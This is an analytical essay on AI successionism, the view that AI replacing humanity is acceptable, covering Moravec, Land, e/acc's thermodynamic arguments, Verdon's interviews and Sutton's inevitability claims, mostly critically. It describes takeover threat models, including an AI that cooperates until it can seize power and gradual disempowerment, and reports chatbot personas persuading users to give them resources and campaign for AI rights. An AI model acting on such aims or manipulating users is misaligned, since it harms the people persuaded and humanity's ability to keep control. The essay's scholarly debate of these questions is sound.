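# Should AI Replace Humanity? Accelerationist Acceptance and Longtermist Concern

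## What it means for AI to succeed humanity

In the debate about artificial intelligence, succession means that AI systems replace humanity as those who steer the future, as the beings whose lives matter in it, or both. Successionism, named by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is the view that this would be acceptable, or even good. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026, Sigal Samuel described a gathering of successionists at an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor". The term refers to an AI so far above human beings that they would be glad to see it replace them.

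Many people alarmed by this prospect are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. They usually count the replacement of humanity among the worst things that could happen. Yet many of them agree with the successionists that a silicon mind need not matter less than a biological one. The two camps therefore disagree about something broader than biology, namely what has to survive for the future to be good. Candidates include human beings, human values, conscious life of any sort, and intelligence that keeps growing.

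The word "replacement" can mislead here. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that AI will do much of the work people now do while civilisation remains recognisable. AI would not have succeeded humanity if it did all the paid work but people still voted, owned things and decided what the work was for.

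### Three separate claims

People who argue about succession often conflate the claims that it will happen, that it is permissible and that it is desirable. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

A person can predict that AI will succeed humanity and be horrified by the prospect. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for the expectation that, on the present course, humanity will lose control of AI systems far more capable than itself and end up extinct or permanently powerless. Someone who holds this doctrine may expect the same event as a successionist who welcomes it, and spend a career trying to prevent it. Predicting succession therefore does not make anyone a successionist. Even if succession were certain, that would not show that it is good, just as few people think death is good because everyone now alive will die.

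Permissibility concerns what people may do or allow, while desirability concerns whether the world would be better for it. Even if AI successors would lead richer lives than ours, it might be wrong to install them over the objections of eight billion people, just as it is wrong to seize a man's house for a family who would enjoy it more. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who considers successionism false and dangerous, makes a similar objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, arguing that most humans want their children to inherit the future and that the main ways around that wish are force and trickery. A choice can also be permissible without being the more desirable one. A couple who decide against having children do nothing wrong, even if the world would have been happier with the children in it.

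Kulveit also finds that successionists commonly defend the modest claim that some form of succession may come one day and may even be desirable, then treat this as a defence of the much stronger claim that whatever succession we get by doing nothing to prevent it will be good. The modest claim is hard to rule out, since people might become far wiser, think the matter over for centuries and choose to hand the world on. But that possibility gives little reason to expect a good result from a handover that happens because several companies were rushing. A successionist can defend the stronger claim openly, but then needs an argument about the successors we are likely to get.

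### Who steers, and whose lives matter

Control succession takes place when AI systems make the decisions that shape the future, whether or not any humans are still alive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) usefully defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people who got everything they asked for from machines would still lack control if the machines also shaped what they asked for next, because they would no longer be setting their own goals.

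Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees, and that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. AI systems might disrupt institutions so badly that nobody can achieve much. That would be a disaster, possibly a lasting one, but not control succession, because no AI would be in control.

Control succession can be mild or strong. In a mild version, a country might let AI systems run its tax office, since an official that provably cannot take bribes is appealing, while its citizens still decide what the taxes are for. Hardly anyone would object to this as a threat to humanity. The strong version is troubling because AI systems act on their own aims and human judgement no longer decides how the world goes, or perhaps even how a particular person's life goes.

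Experiential succession is a change in who has lives. No humans remain, and whatever is valuable lies in the lives of AI systems. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so kicking one wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs only its owner. A *substrate* is the material a mind runs on. Human minds run on neurons, and an artificial mind might run on silicon chips, much as the same song can play from a vinyl record or a phone.

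People who think that what a mind is made of is morally irrelevant hold that a silicon mind with the inner life of a person would be a moral patient, just as a person is. This view doesn't settle whether any AI system has or will ever have such an inner life, or how humans may be treated if one does. I can accept that a stranger's life counts exactly as much as mine without accepting that he may kill me to improve his own.

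If humans disappear and the machines they leave behind feel nothing, experiential succession has not occurred, because there is nobody to succeed us. On the view that only experience has value, a universe containing only such machines is worth as much as an empty one, whatever the machines do.

### Four cases

The two kinds of succession can occur separately, and four imagined futures show how.

| Case | Control succession? | Experiential succession? |
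|---|---|---|
| Humans upload their minds | No, if the uploads are still people and make the decisions | No, if the uploads are still people |
| Humans stop having children and leave the world to AI | Yes, at the latest when the last generation dies | Yes, if the AI systems are moral patients |
| Humans live on without power | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes, if the AI systems are moral patients |

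Uploading a mind means transferring it from a brain to a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), described preserving a person while replacing every part of the body and brain with a superior artificial one. Whether this ends humanity depends on what a person is. If a person is a pattern of thought and memory, people have only changed what their minds run on. If a person is a living animal, the last human dies with the last human brain, and machines with human memories take humanity's place. One of Moravec's own examples complicates the first view. He imagines voters letting someone leave a copy on Earth, adjusted to prefer staying, while a bolder version emigrates into space. Two separate beings cannot both be the one person who existed before, so at least one of them is more like an heir.

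Voluntary childlessness looks like the gentlest route, since nobody dies early and nobody loses anything they asked to keep. But eight billion people won't all make the same choice, and as long as some want children, the species will continue unless someone stops them or changes their minds. Kulveit worries about the second possibility. He points out that some chatbot personas on OpenAI's GPT-4o persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. People whom an AI has talked into having no children have agreed in some sense, but I would not want to treat that kind of agreement as enough to make human extinction permissible.

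The third future, in which humans survive without power, does not require violence. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Kulveit and several co-authors in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences as AI takes on more of their work, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates *domination*, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, from *disenfranchisement*, where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Humans might be comfortable, or even happy, under disenfranchisement.

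Moravec described an agreeable version of something close to this, in which taxes on robot industries fund a pension for everyone and the human race enjoys a "long, comfortable retirement". Humans formally stay in charge, because they keep the vote and the robot corporations have human law built into them. But he also expects these corporations to model human psychology in ever finer detail and to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". If control includes setting one's own goals, these people have much less of it than their voting rights suggest.

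In scenarios where AI kills everyone, the AI is usually *unaligned*, meaning that its goals are not those its makers or users wanted it to have. An unaligned AI need not be malicious. A firm might train a system to reduce customer complaints, and the system might learn to hide the complaints form. The fear is that a far more capable system with equally wrong goals would treat humanity as an obstacle or as raw material. Amadori and colleagues report many proposed ways that humans could lose control, from a single system that cooperates until it can seize power to a gradual surrender of one social function after another. To defend even this outcome, a successionist needs more than the premise that substrate does not matter, because the eight billion people killed would also be moral patients.

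### The stakes for longtermists

The importance of distinguishing these futures depends partly on how much the far future matters. Longtermists hold that people who will live in ten thousand years matter as much as people alive today. Because there could be enormously many future people, they conclude that anything we can do to make those lives possible or better deserves great weight. If ten billion people are born in each century for a million years, the total is 100 trillion people, or more than ten thousand for every person now alive. Philosophers such as William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom have developed this view, and they call an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value an existential catastrophe.

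The longtermist sum is the same whether the 100 trillion future lives belong to humans or to flourishing digital minds, unless one adds a premise about whose lives count or how good they are likely to be. A longtermist therefore cannot dismiss successionism just by pointing to the size of the future.

### Moravec and Land

The idea that machines might rightfully inherit the world is older than the current AI industry. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988), which foresees a "postbiological" world where humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that humans inherit genes but also a growing body of knowledge stored outside them, in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it can pass from one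 generation of machines to the next. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and insisted that what awaits us is "not oblivion", since for him the culture is what has to survive.

In *The Age of Robots* he estimated, from the circuitry of the retina, that imitating a whole brain would take about ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, and he noted that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. He expected robots with human-class reasoning between 2030 and 2040. His early forecasts failed, since the cheap general-purpose household robots he had forecast for 2000 to 2010 never came.

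According to Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec considered the displacement of humanity "not only inevitable but desirable". His view depends largely on picturing the machines as our children, since parents generally want their children to surpass them. But the comparison only works if the machines inherit something from us, and Moravec's *Robot* (1999) assumes that they will "share our goals and values". An unaligned AI, by definition, has not inherited what its makers meant to pass on. Moravec also saw a reason for optimism about machines no longer bound by human law, because he thought immortals with perfect memories would benefit from a reputation for decency. Yet in the same essay he expects natural selection to still determine what survives in space, where an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten. On that account, the machines would stay decent only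 as long as it benefited them, which is less reassuring than the comparison with children suggests.

The English philosopher Nick Land offered no assurance about humanity's future. His most famous sentence, from 1994, is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," which d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a talk called "Meltdown" that Land gave at the University of Warwick that spring.

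Land explains the mechanism behind the slogan more clearly in his later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat works by negative feedback, correcting the temperature when it drifts. Capitalism, for Land, works by positive feedback. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, and the loop speeds up with no target outside itself. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes, and he calls the process inherently nihilistic. Unlike Moravec, he does not present the machines as beloved heirs, and he never argues that they will have good lives. He does recommend going further into the process. He also thinks the time available for deciding whether to permit it is shrinking, so that by the time humanity agrees there is a problem, it will be too late to act.

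### Accelerationism and e/acc

Accelerationism, the tradition Land describes, is broadly the idea that one should speed up the upheaval caused by capitalism and technology instead of resisting it. Land traces it to the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1972 tentatively suggested that the revolutionary path was to "accelerate the process" of the market, and further back to Karl Marx, who in 1848 said he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. The critic Benjamin Noys supplied the name as a criticism. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote a left-wing manifesto that tried to keep the technology without the capitalism, which Land thinks is impossible. Marx wanted acceleration to benefit human beings, whereas in Land's version it has no purpose beyond itself. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in the magazine Aeon, points out that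 terrorists use the word in another sense.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes part of its name from accelerationism but is much less gloomy. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates it to a May 2022 tweet by an account called Beff Jezos, whose owner Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. Its followers want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its main adversaries are the field of AI safety and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, which the name also mocks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those who noticed it.

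People who call themselves "e/acc" do not necessarily endorse successionism. Verdon and another founder, who posts as Bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object to fear as the main guide to innovation. Many people who use the label seem mostly to want more building. But the founders also wrote a set of principles that starts from the physics of energy and entropy.

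## Effective accelerationism and the claim that biology does not matter

The founders published those principles in July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that runs from the origin of life to the regulation of AI. Verdon, who trained as a physicist, later called the list an experiment in applying thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, to the world. Read in order, the points form an argument that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, that intelligence helps matter do so, and that people should therefore speed the process up and have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

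### From heat to capitalism

Living things stay alive by taking in free energy, which is energy that can do work, and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and shedding it, a process called dissipative adaptation. The founders of effective accelerationism go much further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy, which is roughly energy too spread out to use.

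They base this on a result from the 1990s that they call the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem. In its simplest form it looks like this:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

The left side is the chance of a process happening divided by the chance of it happening in reverse. Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

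But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal. A burning log gives off so much heat that the smoke and ash will never turn back into a log, yet a log in a dry shed can sit for fifty years without catching fire. To predict which of two futures will happen, you also need to know how easily the world can reach each one. So the theorem alone doesn't show that matter tends to become alive or intelligent.

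The remaining steps depend less on physics. The founders treat evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence allows faster adaptation. A species may need thousands of years to adapt to a new food, while a bear can learn in a week that bins contain leftovers. Intelligent agents then form what the founders call meta-organisms, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Because capitalism sends resources to the ones useful to civilisation, the founders count it as a form of intelligence, an idea they also find in Nick Land.

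They oppose central control for a related reason. The biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection holds that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves 1.2, so that average fitness is 1.1. In the next generation, the fitter half's descendants make up about 54.5 per cent of the population, and average fitness rises to about 1.109. If everyone had left 1.1 offspring, it would have stayed at 1.1. The founders think that regulators suppress such differences and so slow adaptation.

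The same calculation shows why a rise in average fitness need not be good for everyone. The first group never improves, and its share of the population shrinks to about one in nine thousand after fifty generations. If humans are the first group and AI systems the second, average fitness rises at every step while the human share shrinks toward zero.

### Where "is" becomes "ought"

Most of these are claims about how the world works. But the founders also write that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge the adaptive principle and "help its acceleration", which is a claim about what people ought to do. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. A tendency toward some outcome does not by itself oblige anyone to promote it, just as nobody is obliged to help a loaded die land on six.

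The founders' wording makes it easy to miss that they switch from entropy to utility. They first say that successful matter converts free energy into entropy. Later, when they explain that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", they say that successful civilisations convert free energy into utility. A forest fire produces plenty of entropy, and hardly anyone wants more forest fires for that reason. "Utility" sounds worth having, but the founders never show that the physics of entropy leads to it.

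A reader who raised this objection in a comment under the post gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right that her body would return these elements to the soil, but that is no reason to let her die.

Verdon defended the argument in a December 2023 interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Fridman asked whether one should be sceptical of reducing human civilisation to an equation. Verdon answered that you can believe in gravity or not, but obeying it isn't optional, and that e/acc is "just trying to point out what is" and chart a path given that truth. People do have to take gravity into account, but they can still build a lift and go up. Accepting a physical tendency leaves open whether to go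 along with it or work against it, as medicine mostly does.

In the same interview he gave a different reason for caring about energy. He said effective altruists measure progress by how good people feel, which people can game by scrolling TikTok forever. Energy, he argued, is much harder to fake because it is physical and objective. He wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use, from the amount that reaches a planet from its star to the output of the whole star and then of a galaxy. But energy use can be hard to fake and still be the wrong measure of progress, since a household that leaves the oven on all night uses more energy without being better off.

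Verdon seems to accept some of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took detailed notes on Verdon's later debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy. His *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* records that Verdon briefly conceded that free energy and growth are not the only things he values for their own sake. Another account, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, says Leahy drew out the point that e/acc isn't about maximising entropy, which the account's writer thought obvious.

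That writer also rejected Leahy's charge that Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought". Verdon had said that people like friendship because evolution hard-coded it in them, which explains where the value comes from without implying that people ought to hold it. The defence is fair for that exchange, but it doesn't answer the same charge against the founders' stated aim of following "the will of the universe".

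A better version of the argument starts with an openly moral premise. Verdon told Fridman that part of e/acc is appreciating "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and that this brings a responsibility to scale up conscious life to preserve it, because the options are "to grow or die". If we add the 2022 claims that most free energy lies beyond our solar system and that minds will need non-biological substrates to spread to the stars, the conclusion follows without assuming that the universe has a will. Physics then supplies facts about how to protect something we already value.

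This version has a weak point too. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years without conquering anything. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so conscious life will eventually have to leave. But that deadline gives no reason to build superhuman AI this decade rather than two centuries from now.

### Having no allegiance to biology

"No particular allegiance to the biological substrate" can mean indifference to what people are made of or indifference to whether they survive. A surgeon can gladly fit a titanium hip and still care very much whether the patient lives. Likewise, someone can believe that a mind might run on silicon and still want the people now running on neurons to survive. Even if true, the premise about substrate supports only the first kind of indifference, and the second requires another premise.

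The founders contrast their position with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Some of them, "e.g. Beff", call themselves post-humanists and expect that the light of consciousness will have to be "transduced" to other substrates. A microphone transduces sound into an electrical signal, and the output depends on the input. The founders' wording covers two outcomes. Human minds could be transferred in this way, as in the uploading case, where the same people may carry on. Or engineers could build new minds from scratch while humans die out, so that consciousness continues without any human mind having been transferred.

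The founders add three arguments against people who worry about this. The first concerns philosophical zombies, beings that act as though they have an inner life but have none. If AI successors were zombies, nobody would be there to enjoy the grand civilisation. The founders say there is "no need to worry", because unconscious intelligence would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage.

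This argument has some force, since brains use a lot of energy and it would be odd for evolution to keep consciousness if it did nothing. But that is evidence about animals built from neurons. Birds fly by flapping, and it would have been a mistake to infer from them that fixed-wing aircraft could not compete. The founders' own theory also includes an example that fits the argument poorly. They describe companies as meta-organisms that gather resources, and companies are very good at this, but few people think a company feels anything when it loses money.

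Selection also acts only on behavior, so an unconscious system that behaves exactly like a conscious one captures just as much energy and is at no competitive disadvantage. Buyers might even prefer the unconscious system. If two robots are equally capable but one suffers when it is switched off, a warehouse has a good reason to order the other. Even if conscious systems did win, that would not make their lives good. Pain is useful to animals, perhaps more useful than happiness, so a competitive universe could be full of conscious beings who are miserable.

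Elsewhere in the list, the founders describe consciousness as a phase transition that intelligence reaches with enough scale, much as water freezes when it gets cold enough. If that were true, highly intelligent zombies could not exist, and competition would not be needed to remove them. The founders offer no evidence for either idea. Without the zombie claim, their argument cannot rule out a future without conscious beings.

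Their second argument compares attachment to the human form with geocentrism, the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Verdon expanded on this with Fridman, saying that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences. He said learning this is humbling and a bit scary, but that people survived learning that the Earth moves, and the knowledge brought benefits such as satellites that warn of solar flares.

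Verdon is probably right about the space of possible minds. The comparison with Copernicus also counts against the view that only a human mind could matter. But nobody concluded from Copernicus's discovery that destroying the Earth would be acceptable, and people can want humanity to survive without believing that humans are the centre of anything. Verdon's own example supports their position, since he calls the satellites a benefit because they protect our wellbeing.

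The founders' third argument is that our own form of intelligence would never have emerged if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself".

The Neanderthals, our close relatives, died out around 40,000 years ago, some time after modern humans spread through their territory. Researchers still argue about how much modern humans were responsible. A Neanderthal who foresaw the extinction would have had good reason to fear it. Chimpanzees are still alive, but their survival now depends largely on what humans decide to do with their forests.

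The argument shows only that we, the winners, are glad our branch exists. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees may owe her life to a war, and she can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was right or that people were wrong to try to prevent it. A future AI might be similarly glad that we went extinct, and so might anything else that replaced us and could form an opinion. The argument applies equally to every possible successor, so it can't help anyone decide whether to make way for AI.

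### Does e/acc accept human extinction?

The founders do not write anywhere in the 2022 list that humans should die out, or that it would be fine if they did. They argue against keeping humanity and civilisation "in our current state in a static equilibrium", a position hardly anybody defends. But they also argue that staying anchored to the human form is counterproductive if one wants more intelligence in the universe. Judged purely by the amount of intelligence, a universe full of brilliant machines and no people would be a success. The list gives no reason to regard human extinction as a loss, provided the machines do well.

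Fridman read out four goals from another post by the same founders: to harness more energy, to increase human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth, to create artificial general intelligence and to spread humanity beyond the Earth. A movement that wanted humans gone would not normally favour population growth.

Mowshowitz nevertheless reached a harsher conclusion in December 2023, soon after Forbes identified "Beff Jezos" as Verdon, which Mowshowitz thought it was wrong to do. In his reading, Verdon puts growth, technology and capitalism ahead of nearly everything else, including human survival. He wrote that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself expects would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon thinks this would be good. Mowshowitz was confident that Verdon would accept this description, but stressed that only a small minority of those who use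 the e/acc label would accept it for themselves.

He also passed on a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky said he could debate Verdon in theory, but it wasn't clear what they would debate, because they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. Verdon calls the outcome good, while Yudkowsky calls it terrible.

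If Yudkowsky is right, no experiment on AI systems could settle the dispute, because both men would expect the same result. If instead Verdon expected advanced AI to care about other conscious minds, and would oppose building it if he did not, evidence about how AI systems behave ought to affect his position.

Verdon's defenders replied that his view is closer to the second. They point out that he has said a world with less consciousness would be worth less than one with more, so an AI that murdered eight billion conscious people would be a disaster by his own standard. They also say that he expects markets to keep AI beneficial. On their account, if an asteroid killed every human, he would welcome the survival of AI because some conscious life is better than none, but he does not want AI to kill people.

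The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks. If the standard is the total amount of consciousness, killing everyone is wrong only if the killers don't replace what they destroy. Killing eight billion humans and creating eighty billion conscious machines would be a gain by that standard. To object, Verdon would have to care about the particular people who die, or about whether anyone has a right to kill them, and neither concern follows from wanting more consciousness.

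His interview with Fridman is better evidence that he cares about humans. Asked whether he worried that AI would replace them, he said that we may "dilute ourselves", with many workers being AI, but that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and exist alongside AI that isn't anchored to biology. He spoke, as a longtermist might, of a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. He also named the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and a government as one of the biggest existential risks, because people with that much power "do horrible things". He would have little reason to fear this if he didn't mind what happens to people.

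He would not estimate the chance that AI kills most or all humans. He argued that the future is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow until prediction is impossible, and that people who offer estimates are biased towards frightening stories. But earlier in the interview he had said that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". If chaos prevents anyone from forecasting doom, it should make a better future similarly hard to forecast.

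Verdon has made it harder to know what he believes. He told Fridman that e/acc spread through "meta-irony", which leaves people unsure whether it is serious, and that the Beff Jezos character began as his own thoughts pushed to a greater extreme. After the Leahy debate, Mowshowitz described several versions of Verdon: a reasonable one he could work with, a bolder one who kept switching between modest and sweeping claims, and an abusive one who appeared only on Twitter. The Fridman interview doesn't show which of these versions were joking, but it does show what Verdon will defend at length under his own name, and critics should answer that position first.

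### Whether markets will keep AI on our side

Verdon's optimism rests mostly on customer choice. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so buyers will avoid unreliable systems and the market will favour ones that are safe and do what people want. Customer demand would also lead to independent auditors. He said that e/acc supports making AI reliable, and that regulations written by the big companies are a worse way to do that. Bayeslord had made a similar point, calling this sort of work "reliability engineering" in a post that The New Atlantis quotes.

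This argument is serious when applied to ordinary products. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and a chatbot that deletes files will soon lose its users. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows, and it can't be enforced after human extinction because no one would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $100 million.

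Fridman raised a broader worry from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Verdon that AI development resembles evolution but concludes that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that humans do the selecting and keep running the systems that are useful to them, just as people turned wolves into dogs. He added that humans combined with AI are powerful, and that it isn't clear AI alone would beat the combination.

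The dog example depends on humans controlling the breeding. Humans could turn wolves into dogs because they decided which animals got fed, and the wolves that stayed wild did not become friendly. The comparison holds while people are the customers, but it fails if AI-run companies buy mostly from one another, because those buyers would select for whatever serves them.

Verdon's economics and his physics may lead to different conclusions here. In the same interview he said that we will converge on whatever configuration of matter leads to "maximal growth". If that configuration includes prosperous humans, the market will provide for them, but if it doesn't, his theory implies that they will lose out. The only reason he gave why it must include them is that working with humans is useful at present. People who share his faith in markets can therefore sincerely reject succession and still support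 a process that might lead to it.

When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between stopping and going at full speed, Verdon said that the market would exhibit caution. Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information. Verdon replied that this is why we need freedom of information and speech. Free speech helps people discover that a product is dangerous, but this protects them only if they discover it before the harm is irreversible.

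Other debates suggest that the factual disagreement is real for much of the movement. On his podcast, *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira describes a discussion he had in September 2023 with Verdon, Bayeslord and other prominent e/acc figures. He says that they think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity, because that would be an exception to their rule that accelerating technology is always the best bet. Shapira thinks doom is likely, so he has no reason to make his opponents sound kinder than they are. He released the recording on 30 December 2025, but the arguments date from the GPT-4 era.

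### What other people mean by e/acc

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc is a thin framework from which people can make their own versions, as programmers copy and alter software. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a version called d/acc, which Verdon described as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

Other versions of effective accelerationism are much more familiar. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous supporter urging people to build anything from a family to a spaceship "for everyone who comes next". In *Accelerate or Die!*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced Verdon's movement to his listeners as an answer to pessimism about technology, and as compatible with religion and other ethical frameworks. Lonsdale probably didn't think he was recommending the end of humanity, since it would be strange to recommend that to a religious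 audience in those terms.

The futurist Giulio Prisco accepts even the founders' most cosmic claims but still cares about human beings. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he agreed that we should align with the will of the universe and will eventually have to move to new substrates. But he also insisted that humans need to expand into the solar system this century to keep the spirit alive.

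Someone can also welcome succession without joining e/acc. A writer who goes by Lumpenspace told Shapira that he wants more intelligence in the world, but that he doesn't belong on "Team Beff Jezos". He didn't particularly disagree with Verdon's philosophy, but he cared little about thermodynamics and started from intelligence and evolution instead.

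## The arguments that succession is inevitable or deserved

Richard Sutton, like Lumpenspace, starts from intelligence, and he thinks it settles who will end up in charge. Sutton is a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns which ones bring a reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, which people in the field compare to a Nobel Prize. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons:

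1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four and the conclusion. Each is plausible, but together they prove less than the word "inevitable" suggests.

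### Testing the four claims

People lack a shared plan for the world, but they can refuse something together without agreeing on much else. In 1987 governments on both sides of the Cold War signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An agreement to hold back AI would be much harder, because the chemical firms had substitutes to sell and a country that cheated gained little more than cheaper refrigeration. Still, Sutton's argument requires every such agreement to fail for as long as civilisation lasts.

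Sutton's second claim is easy to accept because it sets no deadline. Brains are physical and people are curious about them, so researchers will probably understand intelligence eventually. But Sutton thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the wrong approach, because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. If he is right, understanding intelligence could take a long time. A company could also build a very capable system without understanding it, which would bring succession closer but remove one of his reasons for welcoming it.

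Human ability doesn't look like a natural ceiling for AI. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which then surpassed AlphaGo. Sutton noted that AlphaZero learned from its own play, with no human games to copy. So researchers can probably build AI that surpasses us in other fields too. Whether they will depends on what people choose and what others let them do, which brings back the question of agreement.

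The most interesting claim is that greater intelligence brings power. It is weak among human beings, since leading physicists rarely run countries, and Albert Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952. It looks much stronger between species. Tigers could kill any of us, yet most of them live in places that people have set aside for them.

Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This leaves out the other parts of that ability, such as money, factories, legal rights and soldiers. It also leaves open what the goals are. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster alive but will never try to take power.

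Sutton could reply that one ambitious system is enough, because even if most AI systems have no interest in power, the few that do will gain more of it and eventually hold most of it. This is a good reply if nothing restrains the ambitious systems. But police can restrain criminals without being cleverer than all of them, and they could have AI systems helping them. So this claim also depends on people failing to organise, which means that most of Sutton's other claims depend on his first.

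Sutton's conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because it includes "augmented humans". If people with AI assistants or improved brains ran the world, his prediction would be correct even though the future would still belong to humans or their chosen heirs.

### The stream and the valley

A second inevitability argument uses history to argue that attempts to hold technology back fail. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. The three work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Their essay is also partly a recruitment pitch, since it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

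Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues also compare Spain with the Aztec empire, which had developed separately for more than 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They conclude that inventions come in an order that nobody chose, and that each arrives soon after it becomes possible.

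This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. It is weaker evidence about what societies do with an invention. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists know, never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Barnett and colleagues could say that this confirms their view, since incentives decided the matter, but laws and treaties also change incentives.

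They anticipate two counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they think that was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Governments have also prevented human cloning, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the right test is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

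That example supports them less than they suggest. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although dozens could probably afford them, and South Africa dismantled the several it had built. Partial restraint may not be enough for AI if one careless owner's runaway system could do irreversible harm. But the risk of falling short is a reason to try harder, not to give up as we might if restraint were impossible.

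Once the counterexamples are explained away, the inevitability thesis covers only technologies that give their adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. An AI that takes power away from its owner is no more an advantage to the owner than an army that ignores orders is to its general. Competition pushes companies and states towards more capable AI, but it also gives them a reason to want AI that obeys. The danger is that they can't tell in advance whether their AI will obey, and are in too much of a hurry to check.

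Barnett and colleagues argue for automating work, which is different from succession. In their example, you can give a cleaner a better vacuum, or you can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect robots to outcompete workers with better tools in almost every job. But the benefits they promise go to people, who would live longer, suffer less and enjoy life more. A reader could accept their whole argument and still want humans to own the robots.

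### Why delay matters

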